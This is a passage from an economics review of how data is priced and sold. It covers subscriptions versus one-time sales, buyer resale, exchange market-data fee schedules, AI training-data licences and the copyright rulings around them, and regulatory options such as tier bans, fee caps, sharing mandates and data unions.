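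The higher revenue also gives the seller a reason to produce better data. In the model, the seller chooses quality x once, at a cost of (x − 1)²/2, and revenue is proportional to x. The best choice is therefore 1 plus the revenue from each unit of quality. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an elasticity of demand of 2 (a firm's sales fall by about 2% when its price rises by 1%), quality is 3.5 under a subscription and 2.2 under a one-time sale. A firm can then make its product for 14 cents with the subscription data or 23 cents with the data sold outright, instead of $1.

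If the subscription service costs 0.5 to set up, in the model's units, the seller's profit is 5.1 with subscriptions and 1.9 with one-time sales. If both sides discount at 0.5, one-time sales are more profitable, earning 0.50 compared with 0.13 for subscriptions.

Liu and colleagues identify three conditions that favour a one-time sale: a seller short of cash, data that ages quickly and a small market. The table applies each condition to the 200-firm example, with quality fixed.

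| Case | One-time sale | Subscription, before set-up cost | Gain from subscription |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides discount at 0.9 | $24,025 | $50,000 | $25,975 |
| Seller needs cash and discounts at 0.5 | $12,390 | $10,000 | −$2,390 |
| Data loses half its value each year | $7,742 | $9,091 | $1,349 |
| Market of 20 firms | $2,403 | $5,000 | $2,597 |

A seller that needs cash prefers one-time sales even if a subscription service costs nothing to set up, because patient buyers will pay upfront for years of use. In the last two cases, a subscription earns more, but a set-up cost of $3,000 would eliminate the gain.

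### Menus and bundles

A seller can also avoid Coase's problem without subscriptions. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li, 2025) models a broker who negotiates with one producer and can make a new offer after each refusal. The broker doesn't know the producer's costs, and a low-cost producer can profitably serve more of the consumers in the data. If the broker can offer a full menu of datasets and prices in each round, it earns as much as it would with commitment. The menu already contains something for every type of producer, so the broker has no remaining type to win over with a price cut after a refusal.

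If the broker can make only one offer at a time, its revenue depends on what producers expect, so two brokers with identical data could earn very different amounts for years. A broker may have to sell at once for the best single price, or, if both sides are patient, it may earn anything up to the commitment revenue. A broker known for sticking to a sequence of offers can keep prices high, because one departure would lead producers to expect the low price from then on. Li attributes this range of outcomes to the fact that a broker can, at no cost to either side, add records to a dataset that the producer can't use. The broker can therefore choose among several later offers that are equally good for the remaining producers but differ in how much they would tempt other producers to wait.

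A large catalogue can also help a seller keep its monopoly power. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers a seller of many goods, of any kind, and one buyer whose values for the goods are independent of one another. Suppose there are 1,000 datasets, each equally likely to be worth $1 or $3 to the buyer. If the seller negotiates over each one separately and the buyer is very patient, the price falls to about $1. The whole collection, however, is almost certainly worth close to $2,000, so the seller learns little from a refusal and can charge nearly that much for the bundle. But if the seller can revise its offers extremely often relative to the number of goods, revenue falls back to about $1 per dataset.

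Both models have a single buyer. They show how a seller can avoid competing with its own later price cuts, but they don't address the loss each buyer suffers when the seller then supplies that buyer's rivals.

### Buyers who resell or share

So far, only the seller could supply extra copies. Most contracts forbid buyers to resell data, but *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) analyzes what happens when they can. Suppose information is worth $100 to each of two buyers who don't compete with each other, and the two sides of each sale split the gain equally. Without resale, each buyer pays $50. With resale, the first buyer and the original seller both offer the information to the second buyer, and the price falls almost to zero when buyers and sellers meet frequently. If each buyer expects to be able to wait for that price, even the first copy sells for little.

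The seller can still collect about $50 by refusing to deal with one buyer until the other has bought. It can recover the full $100 by collecting payment before it releases any information. It first sells one buyer a token whose only use is to spare that buyer from having to buy the information first. The token is worth about $50 because its holder will soon get the information almost free. The seller then sells the information to the other buyer for about $50. With more buyers, it sells tokens to all but one.

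A ban on resale doesn't stop buyers from telling each other what they learned. *Information Sale on Network* (Do, Han and Li, 2024) models buyers who each estimate the same number and see the conclusions of the buyers they are linked to. The seller can charge different prices but must give every buyer data of the same quality. Suppose the number has variance 2, squared error costs a buyer one dollar per unit, and each unit of precision costs the seller 10 cents to collect, however many buyers use it.

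A buyer with no links to other buyers would pay $1.68 for the data that is best for the seller to collect for such a buyer. If the seller sold the same data to two linked buyers, each would pay only 14 cents, because either could refuse and still see the other's conclusion. The seller therefore sells to only one of them. Do and colleagues prove that when buyers initially know little, the seller should always sell only to the largest group in which no two buyers are linked, which is a single buyer if everyone shares with everyone.

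Now suppose a consultancy exchanges conclusions with two clients who never speak to each other. The seller charges each client $1.78 and refuses to serve the consultancy. The consultancy sees both clients' conclusions without paying, so its remaining variance is 0.12, compared with 0.22 for each client. Serving all three would be efficient. The seller also collects overly precise data, with 3.97 units of precision instead of the efficient 3.42, because it ignores how much the buyers could learn from one another.

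In Do and colleagues' model, the seller fixes all its contracts publicly at the start. If it couldn't, the commitment problem would return. After selling to the two clients, the seller could earn another 4 cents by selling to the consultancy. If the clients expected that sale to follow at once, each would pay only 11 cents for its own copy, because the consultancy would pass on what it had learned.

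### What sellers on Datarade offer

Liu and colleagues compared their theory with 3,206 products from 445 sellers on Datarade, a German-based online marketplace for data. Sellers offered 64% of the products for a one-time fee and 81% on a monthly or yearly licence, which the paper treats as a subscription. They offered about half the products both ways, 31% only on a licence and 14% only for a one-time fee.

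The next table shows, in percentage points, how a seller's chance of offering each option varies with its circumstances, after adjusting for the product's main category.

| Difference between products | One-time fee | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller has had two rounds of venture funding instead of one | −6.5 | +3.7 |
| Seller is twice as old | −2.2 | +1.4 |
| Product is among the tenth whose data ages fastest | +17.1 | −10.7 |
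| Market size is one decile higher | −1.4 | +1.0 |

All eight differences go in the direction the model predicts, but most of them could have other explanations. Older and better-funded companies are more likely to have the staff and billing systems that subscriptions require. They may also update their data more often, which makes a subscription convenient for buyers whether or not it gives the seller any power over price. To address this, Liu and colleagues leave out products with daily updates when they test the effect of ageing, which reduces that sample to 709. They don't claim that any of the correlations are causal.

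The correlations are also less precise than the paper's standard errors indicate, because those errors treat each product as a separate observation, while the average seller lists about seven products and probably offers similar terms for all of them. Other researchers can't yet redo the analysis because the data is not due for release until January 2028 (Ma, 2025, *Replication Package for Liu, Ma, Veldkamp, Journal of Financial Economics*).

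To measure "market size," Liu and colleagues matched each product's description to the 30 most similar company reports and counted the industries those companies came from. They treat products matched to fewer industries as having larger markets, reasoning that their buyers are more likely to compete with one another. The measure tests whether rivalry among buyers encourages subscriptions, but it is a poor guide to the number of customers. In an earlier set of 3,683 products, presented in *Data Sellers* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2024), a larger market was associated with more licensing but had no detectable link to one-time fees.

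In the paper's remaining test, data sellers grew more slowly than similar companies, as expected if each new customer makes the product less valuable. Start-ups in related industries gained an average of 581% in value between funding rounds, and data sellers gained about 335 percentage points less. Google searches for types of data also grew more slowly than searches for new technologies. The search comparison is weak because the technologies came from *MIT Technology Review*'s annual lists of breakthroughs, which select for topics attracting attention.

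None of this evidence measures monopoly power directly. Datarade rarely shows prices, and its listings don't reveal which option buyers choose. Liu and colleagues infer from the number of subscriptions that at least half of data sellers can extract substantial profits. But a seller that offers permanent copies alongside subscriptions can still dilute the data. In the model, only sellers that offer subscriptions alone, with 31% of products, have no incentive to do so. The sample consists mostly of company information and business contacts, and only 6% of the products carry a machine learning label.

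### Should competition policy do less?

Liu and colleagues conclude that competition policy for data "should err on the side of less activism". They argue that a monopolist that can't limit later sales has little power, and that monopoly profits, where they exist, pay for better data. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, they warn that regulation could backfire by removing the reason to invest.

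Where subscriptions are common, the case for tolerating a data monopoly depends entirely on the seller investing in better data. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the paper's formulas put consumers' surplus over time at 37.5 with subscriptions and 32.2 with one-time sales. If the subscription seller offered only the quality that a one-time seller would choose, consumers' surplus would be 24.5. Subscriptions therefore benefit consumers here only because higher profits lead the seller to improve the data a great deal. If the elasticity is 4, the seller improves the data less, and consumers do slightly better with one-time sales. A retailer that records its sales anyway to run its business may not improve its data at all in response to higher profits, in which case the argument gives no reason to tolerate its monopoly.

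AI training complicates the distinction between a sale and a subscription, because a developer whose yearly licence has expired may still have a model that retains what it learned from the data. Suppose developers keep that benefit until they replace the model and need a new licence to train the next one. Adding this assumption to the economic model, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives the seller 94% of commitment revenue if half of all developers replace their models each year, 68% if a tenth do and 48% if none ever do. Frequent retraining therefore preserves most of the power a subscription gives the seller, provided that each licence covers only one model. If developers may keep the text and reuse it, a yearly licence is little different from a one-time sale, and the seller's power is as weak as Liu and colleagues suggest. Even then, a seller of training data may find it easier to make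 a believable promise than a seller on Datarade, because it has only a few large customers and each has enough at stake to sue.

The argument is weakest for data that goes stale. In Liu and colleagues' model, if data loses half its value every year, a seller using one-time sales still earns 85% of commitment revenue. Buyers care little that rivals will get the data later, because it will be nearly worthless by then. Liu and colleagues say that one-time sales of such data should ease worries about market power, but the seller offers a one-time fee because it has almost no commitment problem to solve, so the fee isn't a sign of weak power. A company that gathers fresh data every year can sell each year's data this way and keep most of its monopoly revenue without selling subscriptions.

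## Do the prices and terms seen in data markets fit the theory?

In Eliaz and Spiegler's menu, every user gets the historical data and some pay extra for current data. They point to similar plans from two sellers. CME Group sells data from the Gulf Mercantile Exchange (GME) and from its own four American futures exchanges, and Interactive Brokers, a stockbroker, passes exchange data on to its clients. Both publish their fees, so the comparison is easy to check.

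### Real-time, delayed and historical prices

The table shows what CME Group (2026) has charged since June 2026 for data from each of its four American exchanges. According to WatersTechnology's *CME rankles market data users with licensing changes* (2026), CME treats data as delayed 10 minutes after publication and as historical after eight hours.

| | Real-time | Delayed | Historical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
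| Professional viewing prices on a screen, per month | $134.50 | $0 | Included with either |
| Data feed, per month | $610 | $304 | Not listed |
| Right to redistribute, per year | $29,280 | $21,840 | $35,220 |

The first row looks like the menu the theory predicts. The real-time fee also covers delayed and historical data, and the free delayed plan also covers historical data. CME Group (2026) nests its licences for interest-rate benchmarks in the same way.

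However, the price of history is lower than the model predicts. In the example with a long-run variance of 2, forecasters paid 1 for history, 43% of what nowcasters paid for everything, but CME lets people view history for free. This is consistent with the model if users can get the same history free elsewhere.

CME charges redistributors 20% more for historical data than for real-time data. GME, the exchange that Eliaz and Spiegler cite, charges them 22% less. Neither figure is a clean test of the theory, because redistributors are paying for the right to pass the data on to others. CME's fee for historical data may be higher because redistributors of old prices compete with DataMine, its own store for historical data.

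CME charges a separate fee when software, rather than a person at a screen, uses its data. The fee depends on what the software does, is the same for real-time and delayed data, and includes historical data. A firm with four or more applications pays $3,640 a month if the applications trade on its own account, but $609 if they do research, risk management or similar work. A researcher can therefore get real-time data for about a sixth of what a trader pays.

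The seller in Eliaz and Spiegler's model can't see what its customers want to learn, but CME asks its customers how they use its data. NYSE (2025) also requires customers to declare how their software uses its data, and charges $1,000 a month if they declare late. A seller that can check such declarations can give everyone current data and charge as much for each use as customers will pay.

Sellers also base prices on who the customer is. Interactive Brokers' *Market Data Pricing* lists 42 American data products with a monthly fee for both professional and private customers. Professionals pay more for 32 of them, and the median professional fee is about five times the private one. For live prices of shares listed on NYSE, professionals pay $45 a month and private customers $1.50. Both groups get the same data, so the cost of supplying it can hardly explain the gap.

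### Where history costs extra

NYSE has a separate price list for historical data, *Historical Proprietary Market Data Pricing* (2025). A subscription to recordings of its most detailed feed costs $5,000 a month, with a one-year minimum, and includes the previous 12 months. Each older month costs another $1,000. A firm that wants only the previous 12 months pays $5,000 for each, or $60,000 in total. A year's subscription costs the same and adds a year of new data, so a forecaster who doesn't need the new data saves nothing by leaving it out.

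Long archives are expensive. In April 2025, a new subscriber to one NYSE product would have paid about $188,000 on top of the subscription for its complete history, which goes back to 1993. CME Group (2026) also charges separately for the history of a product on option volatility, at a one-off $375 per asset class for each past month.

These plans look more like the variant of the model in which forecasters lose twice as much from errors as nowcasters do, and the seller rations history instead of current data. Some buyers of financial history may well resemble those forecasters. A fund that tests trading strategies on 30 years of prices could have more at stake than a trader who needs only today's prices.

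Interactive Brokers' offerings fit the predicted menu only for clients who look at charts, who can see delayed prices for many products free. For most products, a client who wants to load past prices into a program needs a paid subscription to live data, according to both the company's older manual, *Historical Market Data*, and its current terms. A forecaster who wants to fit a model to past prices must therefore buy live data too, rather than a cheap history-only plan. For CME prices, the cheapest subscription costs $1.25 a month for a private client and $140 for a professional.

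The broker doesn't set most of these fees. It keeps 5% to 10% of the money and pays the rest to the exchange or other data vendor. Resellers also bundle historical data with current data. In June 2026, the reseller Databento raised the prices of several plans, including CME plans that now cost between $199 and $4,500 a month. Databento's *Updates to subscription pricing* (2026) attributes the increases to higher exchange fees and the growing amount of historical data in the plans.

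### What else could make old data cheap

Competition explains part of the pattern. Interactive Brokers gives clients free live prices for American shares from Cboe and IEX, whose exchanges trade many of the same shares as NYSE. Other exchanges offer close substitutes for those prices. CME's live futures prices have no such substitute, and CME charges professionals well over $100 a month for them.

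Exchanges and brokers also earn money from trading, and cheap data attracts traders. Interactive Brokers waives the $10 fee for one data bundle if a client pays $30 in commissions that month. CME charges nothing for live or historical data on its event contracts, which pay out if a particular event happens. A company that earned money only from data would have less reason to give it away.

Rivalry among traders would produce a similar menu. Traders value a live price partly because others haven't acted on it yet, so most would pay little for delayed data even if no forecaster wanted it.

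European law also constrains how exchanges may charge for market data. Deutsche Börse (2026) charges professionals €91.11 a month to view detailed live prices from its main share-trading system, Xetra, and nothing to view delayed ones. Redistributing Xetra prices costs €3,642 a month if they are live and €1,820 if they are delayed. The discount for delay is common but not universal, since redistributing power prices from the energy exchange EEX costs €1,850 whether they are live or delayed.

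In 2025 CME moved end-of-day prices, which summarise the market after trading closes, into its delayed-data licence. Major exchanges had traditionally given these prices away, but a firm that wants CME's within eight hours now pays $304 a month for each feed. A bank that takes five data services for five exchanges in three data centres would pay $273,600 a year, according to an example in WatersTechnology.

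IPUG, a British group of market data users, objects that some firms now pay twice. A firm that gets CME's real-time data from Bloomberg but its end-of-day data from LSEG has to pay for both, although CME's fee list includes delayed data in the real-time fee. In the two-type model, a nowcaster already pays everything the data is worth to it, so it would stop buying if the seller added a charge. If these firms keep paying, the data must have been worth more to them than they were paying before.

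CME doesn't seem to recalculate its menu of prices each year. CME Group's *Market Data 2027 Fees* (2026) announces increases of up to 3.5%, and the new fee list raises the redistribution fees for real-time, delayed and historical data all by 3.5%. The ratios between them therefore stay the same, regardless of any change in the mix of users.

### Licences for AI training

AI developers usually negotiate licences in private, so few terms are public. Reddit disclosed its first contracts in the prospectus for its 2024 share offering. The Wall Street Journal reported the sums in the News Corp and New York Times deals, and Reuters reported the prices charged by Freepik, an image library. HarperCollins's terms became public when it offered them to its authors.

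| Seller | Buyer | Sum | Length | Material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | Google and others | $203 million in total | Two to three years | Continuing access to posts |
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | Five years | Archive and new articles |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Several years | News, recipes and sports coverage |
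| HarperCollins | A technology company | $5,000 per book, half of it for the author | Three years | Selected older non-fiction |
| Freepik | Two technology companies | 2–4 cents per image | Not disclosed | Most of its 200 million images |

Reddit and Freepik have each sold the same material to more than one developer, which fits the finding by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas that most such licences are non-exclusive. Strong rivalry among developers would have made exclusive deals more attractive.

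The sums don't show the full price. Part of News Corp's payment comes as credits. Reddit's executives want visitors as well as money, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). They want chatbots that use Reddit's posts in an answer to name the site and send people there.

Reddit's first contracts date from January 2024, so they should all end by early 2027 unless the parties extend them. Investors had hoped for new contracts, and Reddit's shares fell 21% in a day when it announced none with its July 2026 results.

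Licences are still a small part of Reddit's business. In the third quarter of 2026, its advertising revenue was $847 million (Rijo 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*) and its total revenue was $895 million (EconoTimes 2026, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*). All other revenue, including licences, was therefore $48 million, or about 5% of the total.

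Reddit may give up one of its largest licences. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* links the possible exit to Google's use of Reddit discussions in answers that people read without visiting Reddit. At the third-quarter rate, Reddit earns about $3.4 billion a year from advertising. If the licence reduced that by about 1.8%, Reddit would lose as much as the $60 million Google pays each year.

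The lost business could outweigh any fee the buyer would accept, as in Falconer and colleagues' model of a seller that competes with its buyer. Refusing to sell helps only if the seller can also stop the buyer from getting the data anyway. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit planned to test a login-only version of its site in late 2026, partly to stop AI companies from scraping it.

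### Negotiated fees instead of menus

In most of the models, a seller posts a menu and buyers take it or leave it. That describes CME's fee list better than a contract between Reddit and Google, in which both sides know a lot about each other and either can hold out for better terms.

Suppose a licence is worth $100 million a year to a developer and costs a website $20 million in lost advertising. If the website knew this and could name its price, it would charge $100 million. If the two split the $80 million gain equally, the fee would be $60 million. An outsider who sees only the published $60 million fee can't tell whether the licence is worth $60 million to a developer facing a powerful seller, or far more to a developer that bargained well.

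Negotiation lets sellers charge different buyers different prices. Photobucket, an old photo-sharing site, told Reuters in 2024 that it had discussed rates from 5 cents to $1 per photo, depending on the buyer and the kind of picture. A seller that already knows which developer it is dealing with can do this better by negotiating than by offering a menu.

Image libraries also compete with one another, so none is a monopolist. A developer that wants millions of ordinary pictures can get them from Freepik, Shutterstock, Photobucket and others. Freepik's price of a few cents per image is consistent with libraries competing strongly to sell images that cost almost nothing to copy. But a monopolist could also charge that little if its millionth image added little to a model.

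### What a developer can do without a licence

A developer's willingness to pay also depends on its best alternative to buying. It may be able to copy the material lawfully by some other route, or take the risk of copying without permission. Therefore

willingness to pay = the smallest of: the value of the material, the cost of the lawful alternative, and the expected cost of unlicensed use

American courts began to set the last two amounts in 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use. He also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them, but had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement covers past copying and doesn't license future training.

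Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on the narrower ground that the authors hadn't shown that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence would often win. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. All three were trial-court rulings, which don't bind other courts.

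Suppose training on a particular book is worth $8,000 to a developer. If the developer can buy and scan a second-hand copy for $30 and is certain that this is legal, it won't pay more than $30 for a licence that offers nothing else. If it sees a 40% chance that a court would disagree and award $3,000, scanning costs it $1,230 on average, so it would pay up to that much for a licence. The book's value to the developer affects the fee only if it is below $1,230.

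HarperCollins made its $5,000 offer in 2024, before these rulings, when developers knew less about what courts would allow. If its buyer was paying mainly to avoid legal risk, later fees for similar books should be lower. But a licence may also include benefits that a scanned copy lacks, such as clean digital files, and those would keep the fee up.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm to the authors. Under their reasoning, a publisher can't weaken a developer's legal position just by showing that other developers pay. The publisher has more bargaining power over material the developer can't easily copy, such as posts behind a login or a reliable feed of new articles. The rulings therefore encourage sellers to restrict access, even when copyright gives them little control over training.

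### Charging for each request

Websites can also charge AI companies for each page. In July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare introduced a trial system that lets a site set a flat price per request for AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The site can instead let a particular crawler in for free or block it. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets a refusal that states the price.

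A flat price per request can distinguish between nowcasters and forecasters. Suppose a publisher charges one cent per request for a site with a million pages. A developer that copies every page once to train a model pays $10,000. A search service that refreshes every page each week pays $520,000 a year. The search service pays 52 times as much because it needs current data, and the publisher doesn't have to know what either company wants to learn.

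The flat price is less useful for charging developers by how much they gain from training, because a large developer and a small one pay the same if each copies the site once.

Financial data sellers also charge by use, with discounts for heavy users. Deutsche Börse charges private customers €0.01 for each basic price quote up to a million a month, falling to €0.0005 beyond 50 million. Interactive Brokers charges 1 cent for a quote on an American share. Once a client's charges reach the price of a live subscription, the broker provides the subscription for the rest of the month. Like the token tariffs for language models, these terms let customers with different needs sort themselves by how much they use.

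### Posted prices on data marketplaces

Several surveys cover data sellers beyond exchanges, though most examine how the sellers do business rather than what they charge. Zhang and colleagues describe one that compared 46 suppliers in 2012 on twelve features, including pricing model, and another that examined 180 companies trading data online.

In *Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces*, Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris collected listings from a range of marketplaces, used automatic classifiers to group comparable products, and looked for features that went with higher prices. The median subscription to regularly updated data cost about $1,400 a month, and the median one-off purchase of a fixed dataset cost about $2,200. Products on telecommunications, manufacturing, cars and gaming were the most expensive.

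At these medians, seven weeks of updated data cost about as much as a fixed dataset that the buyer can keep. The two medians come from different products, so this apparent premium for current data may reflect other differences between them. A test of Eliaz and Spiegler's menu would have to compare prices for the same seller's data with and without the latest observations.

Listings also leave out much of the market, because sellers who give quotes on request don't post a price. These sellers may be the ones who vary their prices most between customers. When a seller does post an asking price, the listing doesn't show how many customers pay it or how large a discount they get.

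### Observations that would tell the models apart

A seller may charge a high price for current data because it can't tell nowcasters from forecasters, or because its customers compete with one another. We would learn more from how sellers respond to changes in their circumstances than from a single price list, because they would respond differently under the two explanations.

| Change | If the seller is sorting users with hidden needs | If the seller is limiting rivalry among buyers |
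| --- | --- | --- |
| It learns what each customer wants to predict | It gives forecasters current data | It still limits who gets current data |
| A customer's competitor buys the data | The customer would pay the same as before | The customer would pay less |
| Its archive grows, with the same users | It is more likely to withhold current data from forecasters | No clear change |

CME's fees offer some evidence on the first row. When CME knows that software is used for research, it includes current data at a low price. When a person views the data on a screen, CME can't know what that person wants to learn, so it relies on delaying the data instead. This favours the explanation based on hidden needs, although research software may also pose less of a threat to other traders.

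The contracts for AI training data would be more useful than the total sums. A limit on how many other developers a seller may supply would show that buyers worry about dilution. A lower fee for a developer that already holds similar text would show that sellers take buyers' own data into account. Renewals of Reddit's licences could also help if Reddit disclosed how the fees changed after it restricted access to its site.

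## What would regulating a data monopoly change?

Eliaz and Spiegler end their paper by asking how a benevolent planner would price access to data and what follows for regulation, but they leave both questions to later work. The calculations below use their formulas to try out some simple rules.

The argument against regulating a data monopolist is that it still creates most of the value its data could provide. For example, when half the users are nowcasters and a unit of data costs 10 cents per user to store, the monopolist's database produces a surplus of $1.51 per user, out of a possible $1.71. Recovering the other 20 cents would be worthwhile, but regulation that made the seller close would lose the whole $1.51.

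### Banning tiered access

Suppose a law requires the seller to offer every customer the same plan. With one observation from each period and a long-run variance of 2, the whole database is worth 1.33 to a forecaster and 2.33 to a nowcaster, and history alone is worth 1 to either. The seller would put everything in its single plan, because leaving data out lowers what both types will pay. It would then charge either 1.33 to everyone or 2.33 to nowcasters alone. If λ is the share of nowcasters, the higher price earns more when

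2.33λ > 1.33

which means when nowcasters make up more than four sevenths of users, or about 57%. The table gives averages per user, for a database that already exists.

| Nowcasters | Seller, tiers allowed | Users' gain | Total | Seller, one plan | Users' gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.33 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 0.10 | 1.43 |
| 40% | 1.53 | 0 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 1.73 |
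| 50% | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| 70% | 1.93 | 0 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 0 | 1.63 |

Below 25%, the ban changes nothing because the seller offers one plan anyway. Between 25% and 57%, it raises total surplus. Forecasters get current data, and nowcasters pay 1 less for the same data. Above 57%, the seller charges 2.33 and forecasters lose even the history. Nowcasters pay the same as before, so no user gains from the ban. The seller bears the whole loss because forecasters were already paying all the history was worth to them.

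A regulator doesn't know at first how many users are nowcasters, but it can learn this from the subscriber numbers of a seller with two plans. A cautious test compares the share of customers on the premium plan with the basic fee divided by the premium fee, which is 1/2.33, or 43%. If the share is below 43%, a seller with one plan would earn more by serving everyone than by serving only nowcasters, because forecasters would pay at least the basic fee for the larger package. The test doesn't work when the basic plan is free, as it is for people who view CME's delayed prices on a screen.

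The seller would also change what it stores. If half the users were nowcasters, it would keep 1.06 units of each kind of data under the ban, instead of 1.20 units of history and 1.73 of current data. Total surplus would still rise, from $1.51 to $1.64 per user, while the seller's profit would fall to $1.13. If 70% were nowcasters, the seller would store no history at all, and total surplus would fall from $1.82 to $1.60. When the seller can adjust its database, the ban helps if about 23% to 52% of users are nowcasters, a slightly lower range than before. A seller with other fixed costs of more than $1.13 per user would close at any share in that range.

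A cap on the fee would work better than a ban if the regulator knew how much forecasters would pay. In the fixed database, capping the price of full access at 1.33 would give everyone all the data, whatever the mix of users. With 70% nowcasters, it would also cut the seller's revenue from 1.93 to 1.33.

In the model with young and old customers, a ban on tiers has no effect, because the seller already offers the whole database or nothing. A ban that also covered prices based on declared use could harm researchers. CME charges about a sixth as much for live data used in research software as for live data used in trading software, and under a single price researchers might have to pay the traders' rate.

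### Limiting fees to cost

A fee equal to the cost of copying the data would be close to zero and would exclude nobody. In the example with half nowcasters, opening the monopolist's database to everyone would raise total surplus to $1.69 per user, but a fee of zero would cover none of the storage cost of 29 cents per user.

A fee of 29 cents would cover the cost and exclude nobody, because the database is worth $1.40 to forecasters and $2.55 to nowcasters. Users would keep the entire $1.69. But the seller would make no profit no matter what data it stored, so it would have no reason to choose the right data, correct errors or look for better sources.

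Regulators of electricity and water companies usually deal with this by allowing each company a return on the capital it has invested. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, the company gains by spending more than it needs to, which economists call the Averch–Johnson effect after a 1962 paper. If the two are equal, the company has no reason to overspend, but it also has no reason to improve.

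The effect of limiting the price of data to the cost of copying it depends on why a firm collects the data. A firm like NielsenIQ pays for data in order to sell it, and would stop if it could charge only for copying. A search engine records what its users click on to improve its own results, so it would keep doing so even if it had to provide copies at cost.

### Sharing data with rivals

A stronger rule would create more sellers. If a second firm received a full copy of the database and could resell it, competition would push the price towards zero and every user would have all the data. *Data and Inequality* finds that firms, and sometimes workers, gain from such competition. But its model includes no cost of collecting data, so it can't show how a price of zero for existing data would affect the collection of new data.

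Most sharing rules give the data to firms that compete with its owner in some other market. The earlier example of two firms facing uncertain demand shows who gains. Suppose the first firm owns data that reveals whether demand is strong or weak, and the law may require it to give the second firm a free copy.

| | Owner's profit | Rival's profit | Consumers' surplus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
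| Firms choose quantities, owner keeps the data | $73 | $64 | $132.50 | $269.50 |
| Firms choose quantities, owner shares it | $68 | $68 | $136 | $272 |
| Firms set prices, owner keeps the data | $132.50 | $128 | $285.25 | $545.75 |
| Firms set prices, owner shares it | $136 | $136 | $272 | $544 |

When firms choose quantities, the data owner won't share unless forced to. Sharing would lose it $5, and its rival would pay at most $4 for the data. Forcing it to share gives consumers another $3.50 and raises the combined total for consumers and both firms by $2.50.

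When firms set prices, the owner would give the data away voluntarily. Both firms then raise their prices when demand is strong, and consumers lose $13.25. A competition authority would have more reason to forbid this sharing than to require it.

Both cases concern data that predicts demand. Search records instead improve the rival's product, which helps its users directly. The owner may still refuse to sell them if the rival's fee could not make up for the business the owner would lose.

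### Limits on exclusive deals

In the same market, with an outside data seller and firms that choose quantities, an exclusive sale earned the seller $9 and a sale to both firms earned $8. Suppose a law voids exclusivity clauses. A second copy is worth only $4, so if the seller posts a price of $9, the first buyer expects it to cut the price later and supply the rival as well. The first buyer will therefore also pay only $4. The seller earns $8, consumers gain $3.50, and each firm still keeps $64.

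The law works here by preventing the seller from making a believable promise. This is a drawback when revenue pays for the quality of the data, which is the reason Liu, Ma and Veldkamp give for less intervention. The law has little effect on subscriptions, because a subscription seller already has a reason to limit its customers.

A marketplace that charges merchants for keeping their rivals uninformed is a harder case. In the earlier example with intense competition, it collected $15 from two merchants and gave neither of them any data. If the law forbade such payments and required it to serve both merchants, it would still collect $10, because each merchant would fear being the only one without the data. The merchants would be no better off, but shoppers would gain because they would more often see the product they want.

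Most known licences for AI training data are already non-exclusive, so a limit on exclusive deals would change little in that market.

### Data unions, taxes and prices that depend on use

The rules so far apply to the seller of a finished database, but others apply to the people whose data goes into it. Galperti, Liu and Perego (2024) show in *Competitive Markets for Personal Data* that a market for personal data can fail even when nobody can set the price of data, so more competition wouldn't fix it.

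In their model, consumers can sell their records to a platform, which then introduces them to a merchant. The platform knows what each consumer would pay for the merchant's product and decides how much of this information to share with the merchant. Suppose 40 consumers would pay $1 and 60 would pay $2. Staying off the platform is worth 60 cents to each consumer, and the platform values each dollar that consumers gain from their purchases at 50 cents.

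The platform can help consumers by mixing equal numbers of $1 and $2 consumers. The merchant then earns as much from selling to everyone at $1 as from selling to half of them at $2, and Galperti and colleagues assume it charges $1. Each $2 consumer in the mix gains $1. The $1 consumers gain nothing from the purchase, but their presence makes the low price possible.

The platform would pay at most 50 cents for a $1 consumer's record, but the consumer wants 60 cents, so no $1 consumers would sell. The merchant would then charge everyone else $2, so they wouldn't sell either, and the market would collapse. Each pair would have created $1.50 of value at a cost of $1.20, so the loss from the 40 missing pairs is $12.

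Galperti and colleagues propose three remedies, and each of them recovers the $12:

- **A data union** collects everyone's records and sells 40 of each type to the platform for $20. It needs $24 to pay the $1 consumers 60 cents each, and it charges the $2 consumers the other $4.
- **A tax on data sales** takes 40 cents from each $2 consumer who sells and gives 10 cents to each $1 consumer who does. The government collects $12 after paying the subsidies and can return it to consumers.
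- **Prices that depend on use** let the platform buy records on the condition that it uses them only to obtain a $1 offer. It pays $1 consumers 90 cents each, and $2 consumers pay 40 cents each to take part.

The union in this example leaves the gain with the $2 consumers, the tax gives it to the government, and the third scheme gives it to the $1 consumers.

A tax can also discourage sales when too many consumers sell their records. If staying off the platform were worth only 20 cents, all 60 of the $2 consumers would sell their records, hoping for the low price. The platform could match only 40 of them with $1 consumers. The other 20 would pay $2 and lose the 20 cents from staying away.

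All three remedies require someone to know and verify what each consumer would pay. The union must also decide whose records to sell, because the scheme fails if members can choose for themselves. Galperti and colleagues find that a union run for the platform's profit would sell the same records but leave consumers no better off than if they had stayed away.

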